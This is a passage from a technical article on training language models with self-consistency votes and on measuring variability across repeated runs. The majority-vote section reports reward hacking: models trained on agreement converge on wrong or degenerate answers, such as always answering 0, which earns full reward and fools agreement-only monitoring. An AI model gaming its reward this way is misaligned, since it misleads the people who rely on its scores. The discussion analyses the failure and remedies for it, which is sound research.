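2. Give each response one vote for every response that has the same final answer, including itself.
3. Drop the problem if the most common answer has fewer than half the votes.
4. Pick a response with the most common answer as the chosen one and a response with the least common answer as the rejected one.
5. Train on the pair, giving more weight to pairs with a wider gap in votes.
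6. Repeat with the newly trained model.

The weight w is the difference in votes divided by the number of responses. If eight responses split 5/2/1, the chosen response has five votes, the rejected one has one, and the weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A 7/1 split gets a weight of 0.75. A 4/4 split passes the threshold but gets a weight of zero, so it has no effect. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}} = w\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\right)$$

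where |y⁺| is the length of the chosen response in tokens and α is a constant, here 1. The second term rewards the model for making the chosen response more probable. DPO alone doesn't ensure this. In the example above, halving the probability of the chosen response and cutting that of the rejected one to an eighth would lower the DPO loss just as much as doubling one and halving the other.

Training on agreement makes the model's responses agree more often. When all eight responses share an answer, there is none to reject, so Prasad and colleagues drew eight more at T = 1.2 to find a different one. They also raised the threshold for the second round to 70% of the votes on GSM8K and 60% on the competition problems in MATH, because a bare majority had become easier to reach.

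They trained the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3, now an old model, for two rounds. Another Llama model wrote extra problems, and the vote threshold filtered out many of the unanswerable ones. Accuracy with greedy decoding after the second round was:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.17% | 14.46% |
| Pairs chosen by a reward model | 50.11% | 18.08% |
| Majority answers only, without rejected responses | 56.71% | 16.96% |
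| Pairs chosen by votes (ScPO) | 63.91% | 19.72% |
| Pairs chosen by correct answers | 64.29% | 20.32% |
| Both votes and correct answers | 66.64% | 20.48% |

Votes worked almost as well as correct answers on both sets. The reward model ranked a wrong answer above a right one more often than the votes did, even though it had been trained on data from both GSM8K and MATH.

ScPO did use some labels, though. Prasad and colleagues set aside about 800 GSM8K problems with known answers, and a tenth of the MATH training set, to tune the method and choose which version of the model to keep. Without any labels, they couldn't have done this or noticed if accuracy had started to fall.

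The third test was ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles about who lives in which house. Each answer is a whole table, and tables seldom match exactly, so the researchers drew 16 responses and at first required only two matching votes. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B improved from 11.6% of puzzles solved to 18.1%, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter version's 17.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard ones it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%. The model also trained on the test puzzles, though without their solutions, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

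Much of ScPO's benefit comes from bringing the accuracy of a single run closer to that of a vote over several runs. On GSM8K, the second round raised greedy accuracy from 61.03% to 63.91%, while the accuracy of an eight-run vote fell from 71.49% to 71.11%. A third round added less than half a point to greedy accuracy.

Prasad and colleagues also measured the effect of the vote threshold on MATH. The second column gives the accuracy of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones, which they could compute because they had the answers:

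| Minimum share of votes | Accuracy difference | Pairs | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.44% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.34% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.36% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.76% |

The difference is also the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in reverse order. Multiplying it by the number of pairs gives a net count of useful pairs, about 1,200, 1,060, 1,030 and 480 for the four thresholds. The first three counts are close, yet accuracy rose by almost two points from the first threshold to the third, so reversed pairs seem to do more harm than just cancelling out good ones. At 70% there were probably too few pairs left.

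The weighting raised scores by 1.0 to 2.5 points with greedy decoding. With an eight-run vote, it helped in three of four comparisons, and on MATH the unweighted version scored one point higher after the second round.

### Spread in answers and spread in scores

A vote and a reward model measure different kinds of spread. The vote looks only at final answers. A reward model scores the whole response, including how clearly it explains the steps. In this invented example, each prompt has four runs:

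| Prompt | Final answers | Scores out of 10 | Pair from votes | Pair from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, uneven explanations | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 9, 8, 6, 4 | none | clear explanation over muddled one |
| Hard problem, similar explanations | 25, 40, 40, 40 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 40 over 25 | none |

The first prompt has a spread in scores but none in answers, and the second has the reverse. If 25 is the correct answer to the second problem, the vote also produces a harmful pair. A prompt with high agreement on the answer, like the first, can still be useful for training if the aim is to improve the explanation and the scorer can judge explanations.

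Picking the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses guarantees a gap in scores even when the responses are equally good. If the reward model adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of s to the scores of equally good responses, the gap will average 2.3s with five responses and 5.5s with 200. Drawing more responses therefore widens the gap without making the pair any more meaningful.

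### Temperature and the size of the gap

Temperature affects how often a batch contains a usable pair. If the answer to a question depends on a choice between two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, four runs will include both answers 34% of the time at T = 1, 5% at T = 0.5, and 56% at T = 1.5. In a real model, some of the extra variety at T = 1.5 would be errors from unsuitable tokens.

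Rejected responses from a low temperature may teach more when they do turn up. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, borrow the idea of a hard negative from search engines, where a system learns most from wrong results that look nearly right. They trained Mathstral-7B, a maths model, on GSM8K with DPO, always using a correct solution as the chosen response. They tried four kinds of rejected response, from easiest to hardest to tell apart from a correct one:

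1. a response to an unrelated prompt
2. a response to a different GSM8K problem
3. a wrong solution to the same problem, sampled at T = 1
4. a wrong solution to the same problem, sampled at T = 0.7

The harder the rejected responses were to tell from correct ones, the more accurate the trained model was. Using such responses was safe because an answer key confirmed that each one was wrong. Without a key, a rejected response that looks nearly right may be correct, and training on the pair would teach the model to avoid it.

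Lower temperatures stopped helping once the runs became too similar. In a separate experiment on general instructions, scored by a reward model, results improved as the temperature fell to about 1 for Mistral-7B and about 0.9 for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Below those temperatures, the chosen and rejected responses became hard to distinguish and the trained models got worse. In the main experiments, which drew ten responses per prompt, the best temperature for the same Mistral model was 0.8, the lowest of the five tested. The useful range evidently depends on the number of responses and the training objective as well as the model.

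The other choice is how far apart the two scores should be. The usual rule pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of about five responses. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that this rule often did worse with up to 200 responses at T = 0.8 than with five. They treated the scores for each prompt as roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and marked seven positions: the minimum, the maximum, μ, and one and two standard deviations on either side of μ. These positions form 21 possible pairs, so testing every pair on four starting models meant training 84 models.

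The best rejected response was usually near μ − 2σ rather than the lowest-scoring one. With a rejected response near μ − 2σ, the trained model improved as the chosen response's score rose. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points higher than the usual rule. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.63%, and training loss barely fell for similarly close pairs, so the model had trouble telling the two responses apart. The highest-lowest pairs had the lowest training loss but not the best results. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would make sense if the worst responses have obvious faults that a model learns to avoid without improving in other ways.

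For practical use, they recommend taking the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected one and the highest-scoring of all the responses as the chosen one. They describe the rejected response as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Using the lowest of five probably works mainly because it avoids the extreme tail.

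The gain from the extra sampling was small. With 400 responses per prompt, the recommended rule reached a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual rule. But an earlier paper had reported 48.2% for the usual rule with only five responses per prompt. The 0.9-point difference took 80 times as many responses and, on a test of 805 prompts, could easily be chance.

Huang and Goyal combine the score gap with the idea that the responses should otherwise be alike. Their measure divides the gap in reward (after a rescaling) by the amount of difference of any kind:

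$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r^+ - r^-) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

In this formula, r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards, σ is the same function as in DPO, e is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the model before training. A pair scores high if a small change in the text makes a large difference in quality. Across the training sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Choosing pairs by DCRM also gave better models than choosing the pairs with the widest reward gap from the same pool of responses.

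A current recipe uses simpler filters. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe two open Japanese models whose training ended with a round of DPO. For each prompt they sampled four responses at T = 1.0 with top-p set to 0.95, and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest became the chosen response and the lowest the rejected one, subject to three conditions:

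- The best score had to be above 6.
- The gap had to be at least 2 points.
- Neither final answer could be more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

The length rule keeps the model from learning that longer responses are better. Safety prompts used a separate scale from 1 to 5 and required a best score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. Each model trained on its own responses, with β = 0.5. The smaller model had 154,561 pairs and the larger one had 144,131.

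The number of pairs also shows that reasoning narrows the spread. On a set of Japanese maths problems, the recipe gave 2,251 pairs for the smaller model at low reasoning effort, 1,200 at medium effort and 478 at high effort. The number probably fell partly because the model got more problems right in all four runs when it reasoned longer, which left no gap in scores. A limit on response length may also have removed some of the high-effort pairs.

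### Teaching a model to be factual, to decline or to state its doubt

Agreement between samples can also stand in for truth in long answers, which have no single final answer to vote on. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. Its reference-free version checks each sampled response claim by claim, much as Farquhar and colleagues later did to detect made-up statements. A claim scores higher the more often the model gives the same answer when asked about it. In each pair of responses, the one with the higher average score is labeled as preferred, and the model is then trained on these pairs with DPO.

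A similar approach can teach a model to decline questions. If the runs agree, their answer is the chosen response and "I don't know" is the rejected one, and if they disagree, the order is reversed. In the earlier example of 100 two-option questions, a model always gets 70 right, always gets 6 wrong, and is unsure about 24. With ten runs per question, all of which must agree, the pairs would teach it to answer about 77 questions and decline 23. Its error rate on the questions it answers would fall from 18% to about 8%. But nearly all the remaining errors would be the six questions it always gets wrong, which the pairs would train it to answer rather than say "I don't know". It would also decline about 12 questions on which its most common answer is right.

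The trained model needs only one run per question, whereas checking agreement at the time of use takes several. But the model has to learn to predict from the question alone whether its answers would have varied, and this ability may not generalise to new subjects.

A model that states a probability, instead of only answering or declining, lets users set their own cut-off. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, used a three-stage method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state the uncertainty measured from its own samples.

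First, they sampled several answers to each training question at T = 1.0 and turned each into a vector representing its meaning. They built a matrix of similarities between the vectors, scaled so that its eigenvalues λ add to 1, and computed the entropy −Σ λ ln λ. If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If they form two equal-sized, unrelated groups, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, the same as semantic entropy would give. The method doesn't need a yes-or-no decision about which answers match.

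Second, they used Platt scaling on questions with known answers to convert each entropy into a probability of being wrong. Third, they showed the model a question and its earlier answer, and had it reason briefly and state a probability u. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to increase the reward

$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\; |u - u_{\text{target}}|)$$

where the target is the probability from the second stage. If the target is 0.30, stating 0.40 earns 0.90, and anything from 0.25 to 0.35 earns the maximum of 0.95. The training adds a small set of removable weights, which users can switch on after the model has answered, so the answers themselves stay the same.

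The comparison below includes a more direct alternative, which rewards the model for a good Brier score against the correct answers:

| Method | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| No training, with brief reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Trained on correct answers (Brier) | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
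| Trained on the spread of samples | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Both kinds of training greatly improved the ranking on trivia, with the Brier version slightly ahead. Training on the spread gave much better calibration, including on GSM8K, which wasn't in the training data. It did not rank GSM8K answers any better than the alternative, and an AUROC of 0.667 is modest. The experiment covers one model, which is now fairly old.

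A model trained this way can't learn from its targets to recognise self-consistent errors. These errors have zero entropy, as unanimous right answers do, so both get the same target. The second stage sets that target at about the error rate across all zero-entropy questions, which is accurate on average but doesn't show which answers are wrong.

### When the majority is wrong

Reinforcement learning can also use the vote directly, without forming pairs. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a 2025 method, samples many runs on each unlabelled question, gives a reward of 1 to those that match the majority answer and 0 to the rest, and trains the model to earn more reward. It is called "test-time" because the model can train on the same questions it will have to answer.

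Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.40, a second with 0.30, and various others the rest of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | Most common answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.96 whichever answer is correct. Accuracy rises with it if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 2% if the second is. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the model's most common answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *Detecting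 and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names the loss of the right answer during this process the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window".

Training of this kind can raise average accuracy while making agreement useless for detecting wrong answers. In the earlier example of ten questions, a single run is right 20% of the time on six questions and 60% of the time on the other four. If training pushes every question to its majority answer, average accuracy rises from 36% to 40%. But all ten questions now have an agreement of 1.0, so agreement can no longer distinguish the four right answers from the six wrong ones.

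Rising agreement also removes the source of further improvement. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) repeats the cycle of voting and training on the premise that it should help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single run. As agreement approaches 1, a single run almost always gives the same answer as the vote, so the vote's advantage disappears.

More runs per question don't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a batch of runs has a different majority from the model's most probable answer. The chance that the vote gives a wrong label is then

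$$U = B + (1 - 2B)V$$

More runs shrink V towards zero and so move U towards B, which makes the label more likely to be wrong when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a single run is right 40% of the time, the label is wrong 60% of the time with one run, 68% with a vote over five runs, and 88% with a vote over 33.

The same paper has the broadest set of results for majority-vote training, with five small models and six tests. The models trained on the test questions without seeing the answers, using 32 runs per question at T = 0.8. The figures below are single-run accuracy in percent before and after TTRL on four of the tests:

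| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7 → 62.3 | 0.8 → collapse | 24.1 → 23.5 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 → 70.9 | 2.4 → 3.3 | 29.6 → 28.8 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 → 79.5 | 6.1 → 17.4 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2 → 77.9 | 8.0 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 28.4 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 → 57.4 | 0.3 → collapse | 26.4 → 27.9 | 43.5 → collapse |

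Across all 30 combinations, TTRL raised accuracy in 23, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. Every model gained a lot on MATH-500. The two models that collapsed on AIME 2025 had been right less than 1% of the time, so almost every majority answer must have been wrong. Low initial accuracy doesn't explain every collapse, because Llama collapsed on the MMLU-Pro maths questions after starting at 43.5%. The smallest Qwen model ended at 10.9% on that test, about what guessing among ten options would give.

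After TTRL, some models probably gave the same answer to nearly every AIME problem in every run. Each AIME test has 30 problems, and the accuracy figures are averages over 32 runs per problem. If a model gives the same answers in every run, its score must be a whole number of problems out of 30, such as 3.3% or 16.7%. None of the ten AIME scores before training has such a value, but five of the eight that survived TTRL do.

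Such gains call for some caution. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that other researchers have traced some improvements to meaningless rewards or to test questions in a model's earlier training data, and says it is still unsettled when label-free training works.

Rewarding a model for certainty is riskier than rewarding it for matching the majority answer. The model can earn a certainty reward by becoming more certain of any output, right or wrong. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the RENT method, which rewards low entropy, collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations.

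With majority voting, a model can take a similar shortcut by learning to give the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every run on each problem ended in 0, so each earned the full reward, and anyone monitoring only agreement would have seen a perfect score.

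*TRUER* (2026) discusses a "lucky hit" effect that can hide the damage at first. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 5% of runs, one wrong answer in 20%, and various other wrong answers in the remaining 75%. The wrong answer given in 20% of runs wins the vote and gets a positive reward, while all other answers get 0. The scattered wrong answers correctly get 0, so 75% of the rewards are correct, even though the only answer rewarded is wrong and the right answer gets 0. Once the winning wrong answer reaches 90% of runs, most of the rewards are wrong.

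If every run gives the same wrong answer, the batch contains no preference pair, so ordinary DPO skips the question and leaves the error unchanged. ScPO, however, draws extra samples at T = 1.2. If one of them gives the right answer, ScPO trains the model to prefer the unanimous wrong answer over it. The pair's weight would be at least 0.875, near the maximum, even if the extra samples count as votes.

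Wang and colleagues' remedy has a related weakness. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, makes smaller updates on questions with low agreement, and it stores the runs for any question once they become unanimous. If a later vote gives a different answer, the method discards the new pairs and trains the model back towards the stored runs. This keeps the model from forgetting unanimous answers, whether they are right or wrong. The storage helped on balance in its one test, where removing it lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%.

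PC-Dr.DPO improved on the starting model's accuracy in 27 of the 30 combinations, compared with 23 for TTRL. Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24, but that count includes the two AIME 2025 cases in which every method collapsed.

Other remedies try to make the label more reliable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses reworded versions of each question. It kept the vote's accuracy stable on three Qwen models, while accuracy fell sharply under plain majority-vote training. But a closely related method, Co-Reward, collapsed three times in the tests by Wang and colleagues, as often as TTRL. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) compare the runs' reasoning and confidence as well as their answers, so a well-supported minority answer can sometimes beat the most common one. They prove a threshold for when this works.

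Some methods train a separate checker to filter the labels, but *TRUER* points out that a checker trained on majority answers can inherit their errors. A check from outside the model, such as running code to verify a calculation, avoids this problem. Where no such check exists, a few hundred questions with known answers can still show when to stop training, which is when accuracy on them levels off or starts to fall while agreement keeps rising.

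## Repeated runs in the evaluation of models

Evaluators run a model repeatedly to learn whether a benchmark score, the average over many questions, would come out the same if someone repeated the test, whereas a person with a single question wants to know whether to trust one answer. A score can be steady even when individual answers vary, because the changes tend to cancel out in the average.

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct ten times at T = 1 on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question. Accuracy averaged 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between runs. Yet the model gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on only half of the questions.

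### Average, any of k and all of k

The simplest summary of several runs is their average accuracy, often called pass@1, which estimates the chance that a single run is right. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs is right, takes more care. If an evaluator makes K runs on a question and c of them are correct, an unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{K-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{K}{k}$$

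The ratio is the share of all groups of k runs, chosen from the K, that contain only wrong answers. Ten runs contain 252 groups of five. If three of the ten runs are correct, 21 of those groups are entirely wrong, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

The share of all groups of k runs in a batch that contain at least one success is an unbiased estimate of the chance that k independent runs include a success. Each group is entirely wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the true success rate, so the share of entirely wrong groups averages (1 − p)ᵏ over many batches. Using the observed success rate in place of p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives an estimate that is too low on average. If the true rate is 0.3 and k is 5, a batch with an observed rate of 0.3 gives the correct value, 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, but over many batches of ten this shortcut averages only 0.76, while the unbiased estimate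 averages 0.832.

A stricter measure, often written pass^k, is the probability that all k runs succeed. If c of K runs are correct, its unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(K, k), the share of groups of k runs that contain only correct ones. With three correct runs out of ten, the estimate is 3/45 ≈ 0.07 for k = 2 and zero for k = 5.

Three invented models with the same average show how far apart these measures can be:

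| Success rate on each question | Average | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 60% of questions, 0 on the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 on half, 0.3 on the other half | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 on every question | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Pass@k suits tasks with a dependable checker, while the all-k measure suits unchecked work where the user needs the model to succeed every time.

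Raising the temperature tends to help pass@k and hurt the all-k measure. Suppose that each question for the middle model comes down to a choice between two tokens, with the success rates above at T = 1:

| Temperature | Average | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

In a real model, unsuitable tokens would eventually lower all three figures, and Wu and colleagues found that the best temperature for pass@k can differ between hard problems. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Redux follow the same pattern for strict measures. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the model's average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%, but the share of questions it answered correctly in at least nine of ten runs fell from 58% to 43%.

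### The error bar on a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics of repeated runs, and later work builds on its framework. The paper treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The score then varies with which questions are in the sample and how the model happens to answer them.

Let x be the model's success rate on a question. One run scores 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of x(1 − x). Averaging K independent runs divides that variance by K. The success rate itself differs between questions, with variance Var(x), and extra runs do nothing to reduce this. For n questions, the standard error of the score is therefore

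$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)}$$

Take 100 questions, half with a success rate of 0.9 and half with 0.3. The rates lie 0.3 on either side of their average of 0.6, so Var(x) is 0.09. The average of x(1 − x) is (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15. With one run per question, the standard error is √(0.24/100), or 0.049. The last column of the table leaves out the variation between questions:

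| Runs per question | Standard error, similar new questions | Standard error, same 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.030 | 0 |

The right column shows how much the score would change if someone repeated the same test. The middle column is the one to use for claims about the model's ability at this kind of question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing their confidence intervals only on variation between runs. Such an interval can become very narrow even if the score is a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

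To calculate the full error, an evaluator averages the K scores for each question, takes the standard deviation of the n averages and divides it by √n. A common mistake is to treat all the answers as independent. In the example, counting ten runs on each of 100 questions as 1,000 separate observations gives an error of 0.015, less than half the correct 0.032. An error of 0.015 would be correct if the evaluator had asked 1,000 different questions once each.

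Several questions about one passage, or one question translated into ten languages, carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller recomputed the standard errors for Anthropic models, treating each group of related questions as a unit. The standard error became 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on a set of school maths problems in several languages.

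### Lowering the temperature to steady the score

Lowering the temperature makes the runs more alike. Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller advises against doing this to get a more precise score, unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature.

The argument rests on an example in which the model answers true-or-false questions with one token. Suppose its success rates at T = 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At T = 0, every rate above 0.5 becomes 1 and every rate below 0.5 becomes 0. This eliminates the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated runs at T = 1 could have averaged out the variation between runs, but more runs can't reduce the added variance between questions.

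In this example, lowering the temperature does not affect precision when each question is run only once. The total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, and only its division between questions and runs changes. The lower temperature is a disadvantage only when the evaluator could have made more runs.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. In Miller's other example, success rates are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, and their average rises from 0.67 at T = 1 to 0.75 at T = 0. One greedy run has a slightly lower variance than one sampled run (0.19 against 0.22), but it measures a different quantity. In the example with 100 questions, if each answer is a choice between two tokens, greedy decoding always gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The score drops from 0.60 to 0.50, and its standard error stays at 0.050 however many runs the evaluator makes.

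Wang measured the size of the two kinds of variation, which Miller had not done, using results from many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can work out what a program does, variation between runs was larger at T = 0.8 and variation between questions was larger at T = 0.2. The total was about the same at both temperatures, as expected from Miller's argument. Across benchmarks, variation between runs tended to be the larger part at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, where repeated runs help most.

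When next-token probabilities are available and the answer needs no reasoning, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability of the correct token. This removes the variation between runs without repeating the question. The method doesn't work for models that reason before answering, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model states it.

### Comparing two models

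Repeated runs become much more useful when the evaluator also compares two models question by question. Suppose a new version of the model in the running example is five points better on every question, with success rates of 0.95 and 0.35. The standard errors of the difference, in percentage points, are:

| Method | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Combine each model's separate error | 6.8 | 4.6 |
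| Take the difference on each question | 5.4 | 1.7 |

A difference of five points is clearly detectable only with both paired scores and repeated runs. Pairing removes the variation in difficulty that the models share, and repeated runs reduce the variation that remains. The benefit is larger than usual in this example because the models differ by the same amount on every question. Wang reports a similar pattern for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The standard error of the difference there is about 6 points with neither method, 4 with either one alone, and 1 to 2 with both.

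Miller uses the same reasoning to plan experiments. One example compares two models on 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models' success rates. Going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference a test would usually detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 instead of 1/12 for the variance of the difference in success rates. Correcting this small error gives 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repeated runs help slightly more than Miller calculated.

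### Why runs differ at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but repeated runs on shared servers often differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

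In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, Horace He traces the variation between repeated runs at temperature zero mainly to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and to save time its software splits long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. How busy the server is can therefore change the rounding in everyone's results. He rejects the common explanation that the variation arises because a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result each time.

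A tiny change in a raw score matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two responses differed from there on.

Horace He sampled 1,000 responses to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Most of this variation may be harmless, since both phrases are true.

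The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 responses were identical. It also slowed generation: a test with a smaller model took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same idea into SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

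Changing the batch size doesn't always change the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt with Qwen3-8B. The output from a batch of 8 diverged from that of a lone run at token 58, while the outputs from batches of 32 and 128 matched the lone run exactly. The paper presents this only as proof that divergence can happen, and one prompt can't show how often it does.

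Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across those combinations, in percentage points. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format, and FP32 stores numbers more precisely in 32 bits:

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
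|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length, so near-ties have more chances to occur. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, which also makes its scores unsteady. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Greedy decoding therefore removed little or none of the variation for the worst-affected model. The variation was measured across different hardware setups, and repeats on one machine might vary less.

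According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making models deterministic, Atil and colleagues found that accuracy could vary by double-digit percentages between runs with the same settings at T = 0.

Yuan and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem by doing all the arithmetic in 32 bits. Their software, LayerCast, saves memory by storing the model in 16 bits and converting the numbers to 32 bits only for each calculation. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less 32-bit computation. It recomputes only the model's final layer in 32 bits, and only when the top tokens are close. On one type of chip, this raised the share of exactly matching outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and added about 4% to the response time, but the benefit vanished at batch sizes of 8 or more.

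Identical outputs help people find bugs and check whether a software update has changed a model's behaviour, but they don't make an answer more reliable. A thousand identical greedy runs contain no more information about the model's uncertainty than one. Yuan and colleagues therefore prefer several sampled runs with error bars where there is enough computing power, and recommend FP32 for evaluators who make a single greedy run.

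### Consistent answers at several temperatures

The experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues covered 26 open models, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered each question ten times at T = 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The researchers called an answer consistent if it appeared in at least nine of ten runs. Some of the results on MMLU-Redux were:

| Model | T | Average accuracy | Questions with a consistent answer | Accuracy on those questions |
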